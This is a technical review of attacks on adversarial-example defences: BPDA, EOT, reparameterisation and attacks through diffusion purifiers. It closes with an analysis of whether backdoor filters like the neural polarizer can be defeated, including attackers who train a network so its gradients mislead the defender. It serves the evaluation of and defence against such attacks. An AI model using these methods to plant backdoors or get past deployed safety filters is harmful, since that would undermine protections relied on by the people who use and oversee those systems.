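Suppose the gradient for some pixel is +3 under half of the draws and −1 under the other half. The average is +1, so the attacker should increase the pixel. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so with a single draw per step it moves the pixel up half the time and down half the time, making no progress on average. With ten draws per step, the mean is positive unless eight or more are −1, so about 95% of the steps go the right way, but the attack takes ten times as much computation. If the random transformation is also non-differentiable, the attacker can combine EOT with BPDA.

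### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on defences from papers accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They chose papers that argued for robustness against an attacker with full access to the model and the defence, leaving out two defences with mathematical proofs and one whose designers claimed only black-box security. The attacker knew everything except the outcome of random draws at test time, and used only the type of perturbation against which the designers had claimed security.

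| Defence | How it works | Gradient problem | Accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0 |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from patches of others, for example | Shattered | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distances to their nearest neighbours | Shattered | 5 |
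| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Resizes the image and adds a border at random | Stochastic | 0 |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable pixel values | Vanishing | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the closest one a generator can produce | Vanishing | 55 |
| Adversarial training | Trains the classifier on PGD examples | None found | 47 |
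| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on examples made against an earlier model | None found | 15 |

The percentages don't rank the defences, because the tests differed. Most used CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the test of cascade adversarial training allowed only half that change. Two defences were tested on ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, and Defense-GAN was tested on MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits. Local intrinsic dimensionality was not designed as a defence, though its designers had argued that it was hard to evade.

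In several cases, the designers had attacked their own defense but stopped too early. The designers of random resizing and padding attacked a small fixed set of random patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times out of ten.

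Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust. The combination's originally reported accuracy was 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

The case study contained an error. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) proposed randomly switching off neurons in an already trained network, but Carlini's copy of this defence left out a step that averages the output over many random passes. Two years later, Carlini and one of the defence's designers, Dhillon, ran the published attack on a correct copy, and it mostly failed. But adversarial images made for the undefended network still produced the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time, which suggested that the defence was masking its gradients.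 They then used a form of BPDA that kept the random switching in the forward pass and removed it from the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, which confirmed the original verdict on the defence.

### PixelDefend

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are the closest of the nine to a backdoor purifier, since both use a learned model of clean images to repair an input before an unmodified classifier sees it. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, started from the observation that adversarial examples tend to be improbable images. They trained a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the pixels before it, on clean images. Multiplying its predictions gives a probability for the whole image:

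p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The purifier should find the most probable image close to the input. That search is intractable, so PixelDefend goes through the image once, row by row. For each colour value, it considers the levels within 16 of the original, on a scale of 0 to 255, and picks the one to which the PixelCNN assigns the highest probability given the values already chosen.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps per colour value, the strongest attack that Song and colleagues tried reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 0%. With PixelDefend, accuracy stayed at 46%, and a version that also used adversarial training reached 70%. The purifier lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%.

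Song and colleagues considered an attack on the purifier and classifier together. They unrolled the purification into one long differentiable network and ran an iterative attack on it, which took about ten hours to produce 100 images. The gradients vanished, and the "adversarial" images were identical to the originals. They also argued that because the purifier and classifier had separate parameters, a change that fooled one was unlikely to work on the other, and they invited others to try attacking the combined system.

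An attack that returns its starting images has not searched for adversarial examples, so it does not test the defence. Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through the unrolled network by using BPDA with the identity as the substitute, which is a reasonable approximation because PixelDefend can change each colour value by at most 16 steps. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9%, and adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust. They also object to counting the attacker's computing time as protection, because a defence that takes ten times as long to attack is no more robust than another if the attacks succeed equally often.

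### Defense-GAN

In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) trained a generative adversarial network on clean images to get a generator G that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a realistic picture. To purify an image x, the defence looks for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², using 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points, and passes the best G(z) to the classifier. Because the generator has learned to produce only clean-looking digits, the adversarial noise should disappear.

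On handwritten digits, one classifier had an accuracy of 99.7% without any attack and 98.9% with Defense-GAN under the strongest attack tested, which had full access to the defence. Samangouei and colleagues credited the loop, since an attacker would have to carry the gradient back through all 200 steps, and reported that more steps made the defence more robust. Part of that improvement may come from better reconstructions, because in another of their experiments accuracy on unattacked digits rose from 92.7% with 25 steps to 98.6% with 200.

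Athalye and colleagues tried two ways around the loop. One is reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches over z instead of over pixels and minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong and c sets the balance between staying close to x and fooling the classifier. The gradient now passes through the generator only once. This search always found an image that the generator could produce, that looked like the original and that the classifier got wrong. The changes were only about one and a half times as large as those needed to fool the unprotected classifier. A perfect purifier would return such an image unchanged, so even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would fail.

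The real Defense-GAN resisted this attack because its purifier is imperfect. Gradient descent doesn't exactly reach the image the attacker prepared, and this small error was enough to make the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, as they had against PixelDefend, and reduced the accuracy to 55%.

A 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) showed that this figure came from a weak attack and was not evidence of partial robustness. Jalal and colleagues searched over z again, but added random noise to the generated image and averaged the loss over 100 noise samples at each step. An image that fools the classifier despite all this noise also fools it despite the purifier's small errors. Accuracy fell to 3% with the same perturbation bound and purifier settings as in the 55% test, and to 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues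 had recommended. The successful attack therefore combined reparameterisation with EOT, although the defence had no randomness beyond its starting points.

### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a researcher suspect obfuscated gradients:

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack is probably stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
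3. An attack with no perturbation bound succeeds less than 100% of the time. With unlimited changes, an attacker could simply turn the image into one of another class.
4. Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger perturbation bound doesn't raise the success rate.

Some of these signs already appeared in the original papers. Adversarial images made for a different model reduced thermometer encoding's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' direct attack only reduced it to 80%. The strongest attack on Defense-GAN failed on most images even though it had no perturbation bound.

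Athalye and colleagues said that the list might not cover every case, but later researchers began to treat a clean result as proof that a defence's gradients were sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, which adds random noise of a learned strength to a network's weights or internal signals. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a standard network, ResNet-50, with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet. These are the accuracies with a perturbation bound of 4/255 per pixel, for the version that adds noise to the weights and learns one strength per layer:

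| | Without noise (%) | With noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.12 | 82.02 |
| One-step attack | 61.72 | 71.24 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.94 | 60.60 |
| PGD, 10 steps, with EOT over 25 draws | – | 44.50 |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise appeared to add almost ten points of robustness, but under EOT the noisy network was more than six points worse than the plain one. PGD reversed the ranking in the same way for every version of the noise tested, and in a network of a different type. The table also shows that the checklist can miss this because the noise degraded the gradient without destroying it, so PGD still did more damage than the one-step attack, as it should. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) likewise treats masking as a matter of degree and points out that most tests for it give only a yes or no.

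Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but say that even this may miss some cases. Other failures come from the attack code rather than the defence. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used software libraries returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. They built six automatic checks on the attack. One detects zero gradients, which call for BPDA, and another detects a loss that varies sharply under tiny random changes, which calls for EOT. An evaluation that passes all six can still overstate robustness.

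A more direct check is to test the attack on a network known to have adversarial examples. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) keep all of a defended network except its last layer. For each test image, they train a new last layer to separate slightly changed copies of the image from copies changed by the full perturbation bound. The strongly changed copies are then adversarial examples by construction. If an attack can't find any, its failure against the original defence isn't evidence that the defence is robust. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

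## What happened to learned denoisers against adversarial examples

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN kept only 9% and 3% accuracy once researchers attacked the purifier and the classifier together. Most other learned denoisers did no better under the same kind of attack. The few that kept part of their robustness either replace much of the image's fine detail or use a classifier also trained on adversarial examples.

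### MagNet's autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input to its output. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) trained autoencoders on clean images only, expecting them to copy ordinary images well and adversarial ones badly. They used the autoencoders in two ways, leaving the classifier unchanged. A detector rejects an image x if the copy AE(x) is too far from x or, for colour photographs, if the classifier's output probabilities for x and AE(x) differ too much. A reformer replaces every accepted image with its copy, which should pull a slightly altered image back towards normal ones.

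When the attacker was unaware of MagNet, accuracy on handwritten digits stayed above 99% for nine of the ten attacks tested. Meng and Chen conceded that MagNet fails against an attacker who has the autoencoders' parameters, and in their own test such an attacker succeeded every time. They claimed that it could resist an attacker who knows the method but not the parameters. To make the choice of autoencoder hard to predict, the defender trains many, penalizes similarity between them, and picks one at random for each use. They reported 80% accuracy in this setting.

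Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, simply trained 32 autoencoders of their own. They then searched for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0).

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the classifier's output on images passed through each of the attacker's own reformers Rⱼ moves towards the attacker's chosen label. The third is positive when any of the attacker's own detectors Dⱼ exceeds its alarm threshold τⱼ. The attacker sets these thresholds to reject 1% of ordinary images, while the real defender rejects only 0.1%, so an image that passes the attacker's detectors has some margin on the real ones.

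The finished images produced the chosen label on the defender's version 99% of the time for digits and 100% for CIFAR-10. Compared with attacks on the unprotected classifier, the average length of the change rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Keeping the parameters secret therefore gave the defender very little protection. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that even an attacker unaware of the defense can get through by using an attack that limits the sum of the pixel changes instead of the straight-line distance.

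Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar purifier whose designers trained it on adversarial examples from a one-step attack. They ran an existing attack on the purifier and classifier together, and it worked every time. The attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before purification and 5.8 after it, so the purifier was amplifying the disturbance it was supposed to remove.

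### The guided denoiser

Denoisers that restore pixels have another weakness, which Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, call error amplification. The denoiser leaves a little adversarial noise behind, and this grows from layer to layer in the classifier until it changes the label. They therefore trained their denoiser to restore the classifier's response to the image:

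L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoiser's output for the adversarial version, and f_l is the output of layer l in the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes versions of the guided denoiser that use the last convolutional layer or the final scores, and another that trains the denoiser directly on the correct labels. The guided denoiser won first place among the defences in that competition, part of the NIPS machine-learning conference.

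Liao and colleagues claimed robustness to white-box attacks, but their white-box attacker knew only the classifier and computed gradients without the denoiser. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network with no randomness, so an attacker who knows about it needs no special technique. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. With a per-pixel bound of 4/255, stricter than in the original paper, they reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%, and their targeted attacks succeeded every time.

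This failure differs from most of those in the 2018 case study because the gradients were sound, but the original evaluation had computed them without the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini argue that resisting attackers who are unaware of the defence is not a useful result, because many earlier schemes already did so and a serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

### Denoising blocks inside the network

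Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, moved the denoiser inside the classifier, which makes their design the closest of these to a purification layer. Small changes to an image can cause large, noisy changes in a network's internal features, so they added blocks between layers to smooth those features. They tried simple filters, such as the mean or median of neighbouring positions, but non-local means worked best. It replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions, so it can average similar regions together even when they are far apart.

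Xie and colleagues trained their denoising blocks together with all the other layers on adversarial examples, whereas the designers of the polarizer froze the rest of the network. *Defense against adversarial attacks on deep convolutional neural networks through nonlocal denoising* (2022) reports that Xie and colleagues' network reached 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack, compared with 27.9% for the earlier method. The network also came first in a 2018 competition, scoring 50.6% against 48 attacks, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

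The gap of almost 28 points is between two complete systems, and the better one included adversarial training of the whole network, so the gap can't be credited to the denoising blocks alone. Isolating their contribution would require comparing networks that differ only in whether they have the blocks. Other results suggest that most of the gain came from adversarial training. In the 2018 case study, adversarial training on its own kept 47% accuracy, while MagNet, APE-GAN and the guided denoiser, which all protected a classifier with ordinary training, kept essentially none. Xie and colleagues' result is good evidence for robust training with denoising blocks, but it offers little support for adding such a block to a finished network.

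### Diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In 2022, Nie and colleagues turned such a model into a purifier called DiffPure. It first adds noise to the incoming image x:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where ε is random noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The added noise should drown the attacker's small change, and the model should rebuild a natural image from what is left. With too little noise the attacker's change survives, and with too much the object in the picture is lost.

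An exact attack has to carry the gradient back through every denoising step. There may be hundreds, so this can take more memory than a graphics processor has. DiffPure saved memory with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate images with a numerical solver instead of storing them. It reported that a large classifier kept 71.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

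Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the solver's errors were spoiling the gradients. They replaced the long denoising process with a surrogate that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. The surrogate fits in memory, so the attacker can differentiate straight through it. The attacker follows those gradients but still has to fool the full defence. Lee and Kim tested four purifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same bound and a smaller classifier:

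| Purifier | How it works | Earlier kind of attack | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with direct gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adds noise and removes it | PGD with the adjoint method | 74.38 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | Same, but steers each step towards the input image | BPDA | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| ADP | Uses an older relative of diffusion models | BPDA | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DISCO | Predicts clean colour values from local features | BPDA | 47.18 | 0.00 |

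BPDA, which broke PixelDefend, did badly against DiffPure, leaving it with 81.45% accuracy and making it look even more robust than the adjoint method had. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests this is because the identity is a fair substitute for blurring or JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images.

One form of steering in GDMP raised accuracy on clean images from 87.70% to 93.75% but lowered accuracy under attack from 38.44% to 6.88%, presumably because pulling the output towards the input also restores the attacker's change. A designer who tested only with the weaker BPDA attack would have missed most of this loss, because accuracy under BPDA fell only from 75.23% to 74.02%.

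Later attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy further. For the large classifier, Lee and Kim had reduced it from the original 71.29% to 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% with full gradients and more random draws per step, and found that still more steps or draws didn't strengthen the attack. This didn't prove that diffusion purifiers protected nearly half of the images.

### What counts as one attempt

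Most of those evaluations purified the finished adversarial image once and checked the label. But DiffPure draws new noise each time, so the same image may fool the classifier on one attempt and not on the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that a single check underestimates the risk if the attacker can resubmit the image. If 20% of the purified versions of an image fool the classifier, an attacker who submits it ten times will succeed at least once 89% of the time. The defender can also purify the image ten times and take the most common label. In the same example, six or more of the ten labels would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

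Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, measured both. They also found errors in the earlier code for computing exact gradients. Some programs, for example, rounded the time steps differently in the forward and backward passes, so the gradient belonged to a slightly different computation from the one that produced the image. These are their results on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and corrected gradients:

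| Purifier | Accuracy if one wrong label in ten counts as a failure (%) | Accuracy by majority vote of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| GDMP | 7.03 | 16.80 |

The first column is a harsh measure of the defence because the check is repeated after each of up to 100 attack steps, giving the attacker many chances to succeed by luck. The majority vote better measures the accuracy a careful defender could keep. By that measure, DiffPure still keeps a substantial share, though its accuracy without an attack was 91.02%.

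A newer purifier, MimicDiffusion, lost far more accuracy once the attack on it was corrected. It builds its output from pure noise and uses the submitted image only to steer the process. Its designers reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. However, the gradient can reach the input only through the steering, and computing it requires second derivatives. Standard software leaves these out by default, so the original attack had no meaningful gradient to follow. With the second derivatives included, accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote of 128 purifications, and 2.73% when any wrong label among the 128 counted as a failure.

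Kassis and colleagues explain these results by arguing that an attacker can fool a diffusion model just like any other network. Using diffusion models as purifiers relies on the assumption that they turn any input into a natural image of the right object. But an attack with accurate gradients changes how the model denoises, steering it towards images that the classifier gets wrong.

They also built an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together. The purifier's noise easily covers the fine-grained patterns that ordinary attacks make by changing each pixel separately, but smooth changes over larger areas survive better. This attack reduced accuracy to between 0% and 3.13% across two datasets, five classifiers and both purifiers, even with majority voting. The defences had claimed security against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. This attack instead limits an automatic measure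 of visible difference, so it is a different test, though a real-world attacker need not respect either limit.

Researchers who propose new purifiers have started to test them against this attack. *TARO* (2026) finds that two standard diffusion purifiers keep 0.0% accuracy under it on CIFAR-10, while its own purifier keeps substantially more. The new purifier's designers ran that test, with 64 images in each of three trials, so it is too early to conclude that their purifier withstands the attack.

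### Compression and realistic reconstructions

Compressing an image discards fine detail, which may include an attacker's changes. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) asked which compression models make good purifiers. They distinguished between distortion, which is how much a reconstruction differs from the original, and realism, which is how closely reconstructions as a group resemble natural images. If the exact texture of a tree is lost in compression, a realistic model will generate plausible leaves, while a less realistic one may leave a blur.

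One of their models, CRDR, has a setting for realism, so they could change it and keep the rest of the design. They attacked it with PGD through the whole pipeline, using a standard ImageNet classifier and 5,000 images. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Bound per pixel | Low realism, 10 steps | Low realism, 400 steps | High realism, 10 steps | High realism, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
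| No attack | 46.14 | 46.14 | 62.02 | 62.02 |
| 2/255 | 26.40 | 19.60 | 46.08 | 36.92 |
| 4/255 | 16.24 | 7.68 | 36.10 | 19.22 |
| 8/255 | 8.56 | 1.52 | 24.36 | 6.46 |
| 16/255 | 3.84 | 0.26 | 13.86 | 1.30 |

The realistic version does better partly because the classifier recognises more of its reconstructed images even without an attack. But realism also helped under attack. At 4/255, after 400 steps, the realistic version kept 31% of its clean accuracy and the other version kept 17%. The length of the attack matters almost as much as realism. Räber and colleagues used ten steps for most of their comparisons, and at 4/255 this made the realistic version look nearly twice as robust as it was after 400 steps. Accuracy fell by less than a point between 200 and 400 steps, so the attack had almost stopped improving by then.

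They also checked for obfuscated gradients. Hyperprior, an older and less realistic compression model, had them. Direct PGD at 4/255 left its accuracy at about 79%, almost the same as without an attack, and replacing the gradient with random numbers worked just as well. They then trained a separate network to imitate the compression model and used it for the backward pass, a form of BPDA, which cut accuracy to 0.98%. Against the realistic version of CRDR, direct gradients worked better than this form of BPDA at 4/255, which suggests that they carried real information. The attack improved slightly when it took its gradients from a less realistic setting of the same model, so some masking remained.

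The same four researchers had argued in an earlier paper that compressing an image repeatedly strengthens the defence. *Keep It Real* corrects this. Against 50 rounds of JPEG compression, an attack that differentiated through all 50 rounds left 67.92% accuracy, while one that differentiated through just one round left 7.10%.

A small test by Räber and colleagues didn't support their hope that diffusion models, which are more realistic still, might be harder to attack. Starting with 64 images that the system classified correctly, they attacked a shortened version of Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier at 8/255. Over the second half of the attack, an average of 28.1% were correct, and only 14.1% had stayed correct throughout. The test took two data-centre graphics processors two days. They also tried the imitation network that had broken Hyperprior. This attack failed completely, leaving accuracy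 at 69% against 68% without an attack, so a researcher who ran only this one could have reported that the defence was robust.

### A recent defence for audio

Researchers still test diffusion purifiers using BPDA with EOT, despite Lee and Kim's findings. *NADD* (2026) uses it to compare its purifier with older ones, but also attacks with PGD and EOT over 20 random draws, on 512 images. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) uses BPDA for its only test against an informed attacker. Its purifier protects detectors of computer-generated speech from attackers who slightly alter a fake recording so that it passes as genuine.

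Their system first purifies the recording lightly and compares the detector's scores before and after. A large drop in the score for genuine speech suggests tampering, so the system then purifies the recording strongly. Otherwise it passes the original to the detector. The results below are equal error rates, the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fake speech as often as it rejects genuine speech. This rate is 0% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing.

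| | AASIST detector (%) | RawGAT-ST detector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack, no defence | 64.17 | 23.33 |
| With defence, attacker unaware of it | 4.25 | 4.33 |
| With defence, attacker aware of it | 25.00 | 13.33 |

The informed attacker succeeded mostly by avoiding the strong purification. The system flagged over 90% of altered recordings from unaware attackers but only about a third of those from informed ones. On AASIST, rounding the audio values did better than the new defence, with an error rate of 16.67% under its own BPDA attack.

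The true error rates against a determined attacker are probably higher. Kayhan and Yan used 20 steps with eight random draws each, on 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, and they say a larger attack might do more damage. Using BPDA may also have weakened the attack. For images, Kassis and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 72.27% accuracy by majority vote under BPDA, but 39.45% under exact gradients. The attack also optimized only for a high final score, with no separate term for staying below the alarm threshold. Carlini and Wagner had included such a term against MagNet's detectors nine years earlier.

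### What the partial survivors had in common

MagNet, APE-GAN, the guided denoiser, DISCO and the less realistic compression models lost all or nearly all of their protection. They pass a fairly close copy of the input to a classifier with no robustness of its own, so an attacker only needs to find a change that survives the copying. Gradients through the purifier or a good substitute are enough to find one. MagNet's random choice of autoencoder didn't help because the autoencoders were too alike.

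DiffPure with majority voting and the realistic version of CRDR kept part of their robustness under the per-pixel bounds tested. Both replace much of the image's fine detail, so the attacker needs a change that still works after the replacement. DiffPure adds random noise and rebuilds the picture, while CRDR invents texture. But CRDR lowered the classifier's clean accuracy from about 80% to 62%, and Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier took over an hour to process 100 images. The protection also weakened when the attacker could make larger changes or, for DiffPure, smoother ones.

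Neither purifier was a good substitute for adversarial training. In Lee and Kim's comparison on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained classifier of the same size as DiffPure's kept 63.38% accuracy under the stronger of two attacks, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure. Placing a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier also lowered its accuracy under attack, from 69.03% to 58.24%, and to 52.97% with more noise. When Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of 11 of the most robust ImageNet classifiers available, accuracy under attack fell for every one.

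## Does the record of broken defences apply to backdoor filters?

The case against backdoor filters is an argument by analogy:

1. Learned purifiers for adversarial examples looked strong against fixed attacks.
2. Attacks designed around each purifier then broke most of them.
3. Backdoor filters are also learned purifiers, and their designers have tested them mainly on fixed attacks.
4. So attacks designed around backdoor filters will break most of them.

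The first three statements are roughly true. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because a purifier for adversarial examples and a backdoor filter are meant to do different things.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise is safe, as MagNet's 99% accuracy on digits and the guided denoiser's competition win illustrate. The second is true of most of the purifiers described above, but they aren't a random sample, since successful attacks are easier to publish than failed ones. Attackers also have the easier task because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

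The neural polarizer fits the third premise. In the 2023 and 2025 papers by Zhu and colleagues, the attacker knew about the polarizer in only one test, which used adversarially trained networks.

The last step of the argument is doubtful because a backdoor filter has a narrower goal than a purifier for adversarial examples. The purifier is meant to ensure that no change within the perturbation bound fools the classifier, even when the attacker can search for a different change for every image. The filter only has to stop the attacker's trigger from working. Even ordinary networks without a backdoor have almost no resistance to adversarial changes, so a filter that fails to stop them may still have removed the backdoor. If PGD pushes a purified model to the target label, the backdoor may have played no part. Researchers can check this by running the same attack on a clean model.

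The guarantee in the 2025 paper, however, needs something close to the stronger promise. It limits the attack success rate (ASR) only if few images have a perturbation of length 3 or less that leads to the target label. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If these run from 0 to 1, changing each by up to 0.031 gives a perturbation of length at most 0.031 × √3072 ≈ 1.7, so the bound of 3 includes every perturbation allowed in the usual per-pixel test. A whole network with adversarial training kept only 47% accuracy in that test. The guarantee's condition is somewhat easier to meet because it counts only perturbations towards one label, but a single linear layer in a frozen network is probably far from meeting it. The filter therefore more likely achieved low ASRs in the experiments by blocking those particular triggers than by blocking every perturbation within the bound.

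### What favours the defender

The people who broke PixelDefend and Defense-GAN could experiment on the finished purifiers. But a backdoor attacker has to finish the backdoor before the filter exists, and may never see the clean images that the defender uses to train the filter.

Secrecy did little to protect MagNet, because the attackers trained their own autoencoders and attacked those. A backdoor attacker could likewise train a substitute polarizer. Every polarizer for a given network starts as the identity and trains against perturbations of the same frozen weights, so two polarizers trained on different images may well turn out alike. But an attacker who tests the backdoor against a substitute while planting it can't change the network's weights later if the defender's polarizer turns out differently.

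Attackers can still plan for changes a buyer will make later. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant in the original model and activate when someone compresses it, for example by rounding its weights to a lower precision. Simple rounding is easier to predict than a trained filter because it doesn't depend on the defender's images.

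The trigger may also be fixed by the time the filter is in place. An attacker who has already put stickers on road signs can't compute a new change for each photograph, as PGD can by adjusting all 3,072 values of every image separately. With a fixed patch, the filter has a single pattern to block.

### What favours the attacker

The attacker's biggest advantage against a backdoor filter is that they may have trained the network that contains it. The attacker's weights would then produce the features that enter the filter and turn its output into a label. Attackers in the record on adversarial examples had no comparable advantage. MagNet and the guided denoiser, for example, protected honestly trained classifiers.

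The defender also computes gradients through those weights when looking for stand-ins for the trigger, so obfuscated gradients could hurt the defender. An attacker could train the network so that its gradients lead the defender's PGD to perturbations that have little to do with the trigger, and the defender would then train the filter on those. This may be easy because Zhu and colleagues use only five PGD steps, and even ten-step attacks missed a lot in the compression experiments. A suspicious defender could use more steps, or borrow BPDA and EOT from the attackers, but the filter would then take longer to train.

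The attacker also chooses the trigger. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues (2025) describe semantic triggers, which are meaningful features of a scene such as a pair of glasses, as "previously unsolved" by defences. None of the ten attacks in the polarizer papers uses a semantic trigger. An attacker who controls the input at the time of use can also submit a different trigger from the one they planted.

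### Gradients through a linear layer

Obfuscated gradients caused most of the failures in the 2018 case study, but they are unlikely to be the polarizer's main problem. At each grid position, the trained polarizer computes

u = Am + b,

where m is the list of channel values, A a fixed matrix and b a constant. It contains no rounding, randomness or long loop. The gradient of the loss L passes back through it as

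∇ₘL = Aᵀ∇ᵤL.

Suppose the filter completely cancels a trigger that shifts the channel values in direction v, so that Av = 0. The slope of the loss in that direction is vᵀAᵀ∇ᵤL = (Av)ᵀ∇ᵤL = 0, so an attacker gets no signal along v. A change along v has no effect however large it is, because A(m + tv) + b = Am + b for any number t. This differs from masking by rounding pixel values, where a larger change does alter the output.

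An attacker who has the trained layer can therefore differentiate through the purified model. Athalye and colleagues note that this is often enough to defeat a smooth purifier. The class-conditional version has one discrete step, the choice of filter, but the attacker knows which label they want. They can fix the filter for that label and search for an image that the network gives that label both with and without the filter. The frozen weights around the layer could still mask gradients.

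A stuck gradient-based attack can't explain the polarizer's low published ASRs, because measuring ASR doesn't involve following a gradient. The tester adds the trigger to each image and counts how many images get the attacker's label. The more likely weakness is that the perturbations used in training differ from the attacker's actual trigger.

Other backdoor defences depend on a simulated trigger too. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign images a given label. In the 2023 comparison on CIFAR-10, it left four of the eight backdoors unchanged, with ASRs between 97.07% and 99.76%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its focus on small, universal changes, which they say makes it ineffective against triggers that are large or vary between images. Li (2025) proposes a defence that, like the polarizer, does not change the poisoned model's parameters. It corrects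 the statistical shift that a trigger causes, but a detector must first reconstruct the trigger.

The polarizer's own results suggest that a better guess at the target label isn't always enough to remove a backdoor. One variant was given the attacker's real target and trained on a separate perturbation for each image. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ASR of WaNet, a backdoor triggered by a slight warp, only to 7.47%, while the ordinary polarizer, which had to guess the label, reduced it to 0.80%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that disturbing the network more broadly works better against a warp. The variant also gave less weight to the losses on perturbed images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the label.

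### Trigger size

The guarantee holds only for triggers within the perturbation bound, which is 3 for CIFAR-10. A 3×3 patch covers nine pixels with three colour values each, or 27 values. If each value can change by at most 1, the longest possible change is √(27 × 1²) ≈ 5.2. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Patch | Colour values covered | Longest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 3 | 1.7 |
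| 2×2 | 12 | 3.5 |
| 3×3 | 27 | 5.2 |
| 4×4 | 48 | 6.9 |

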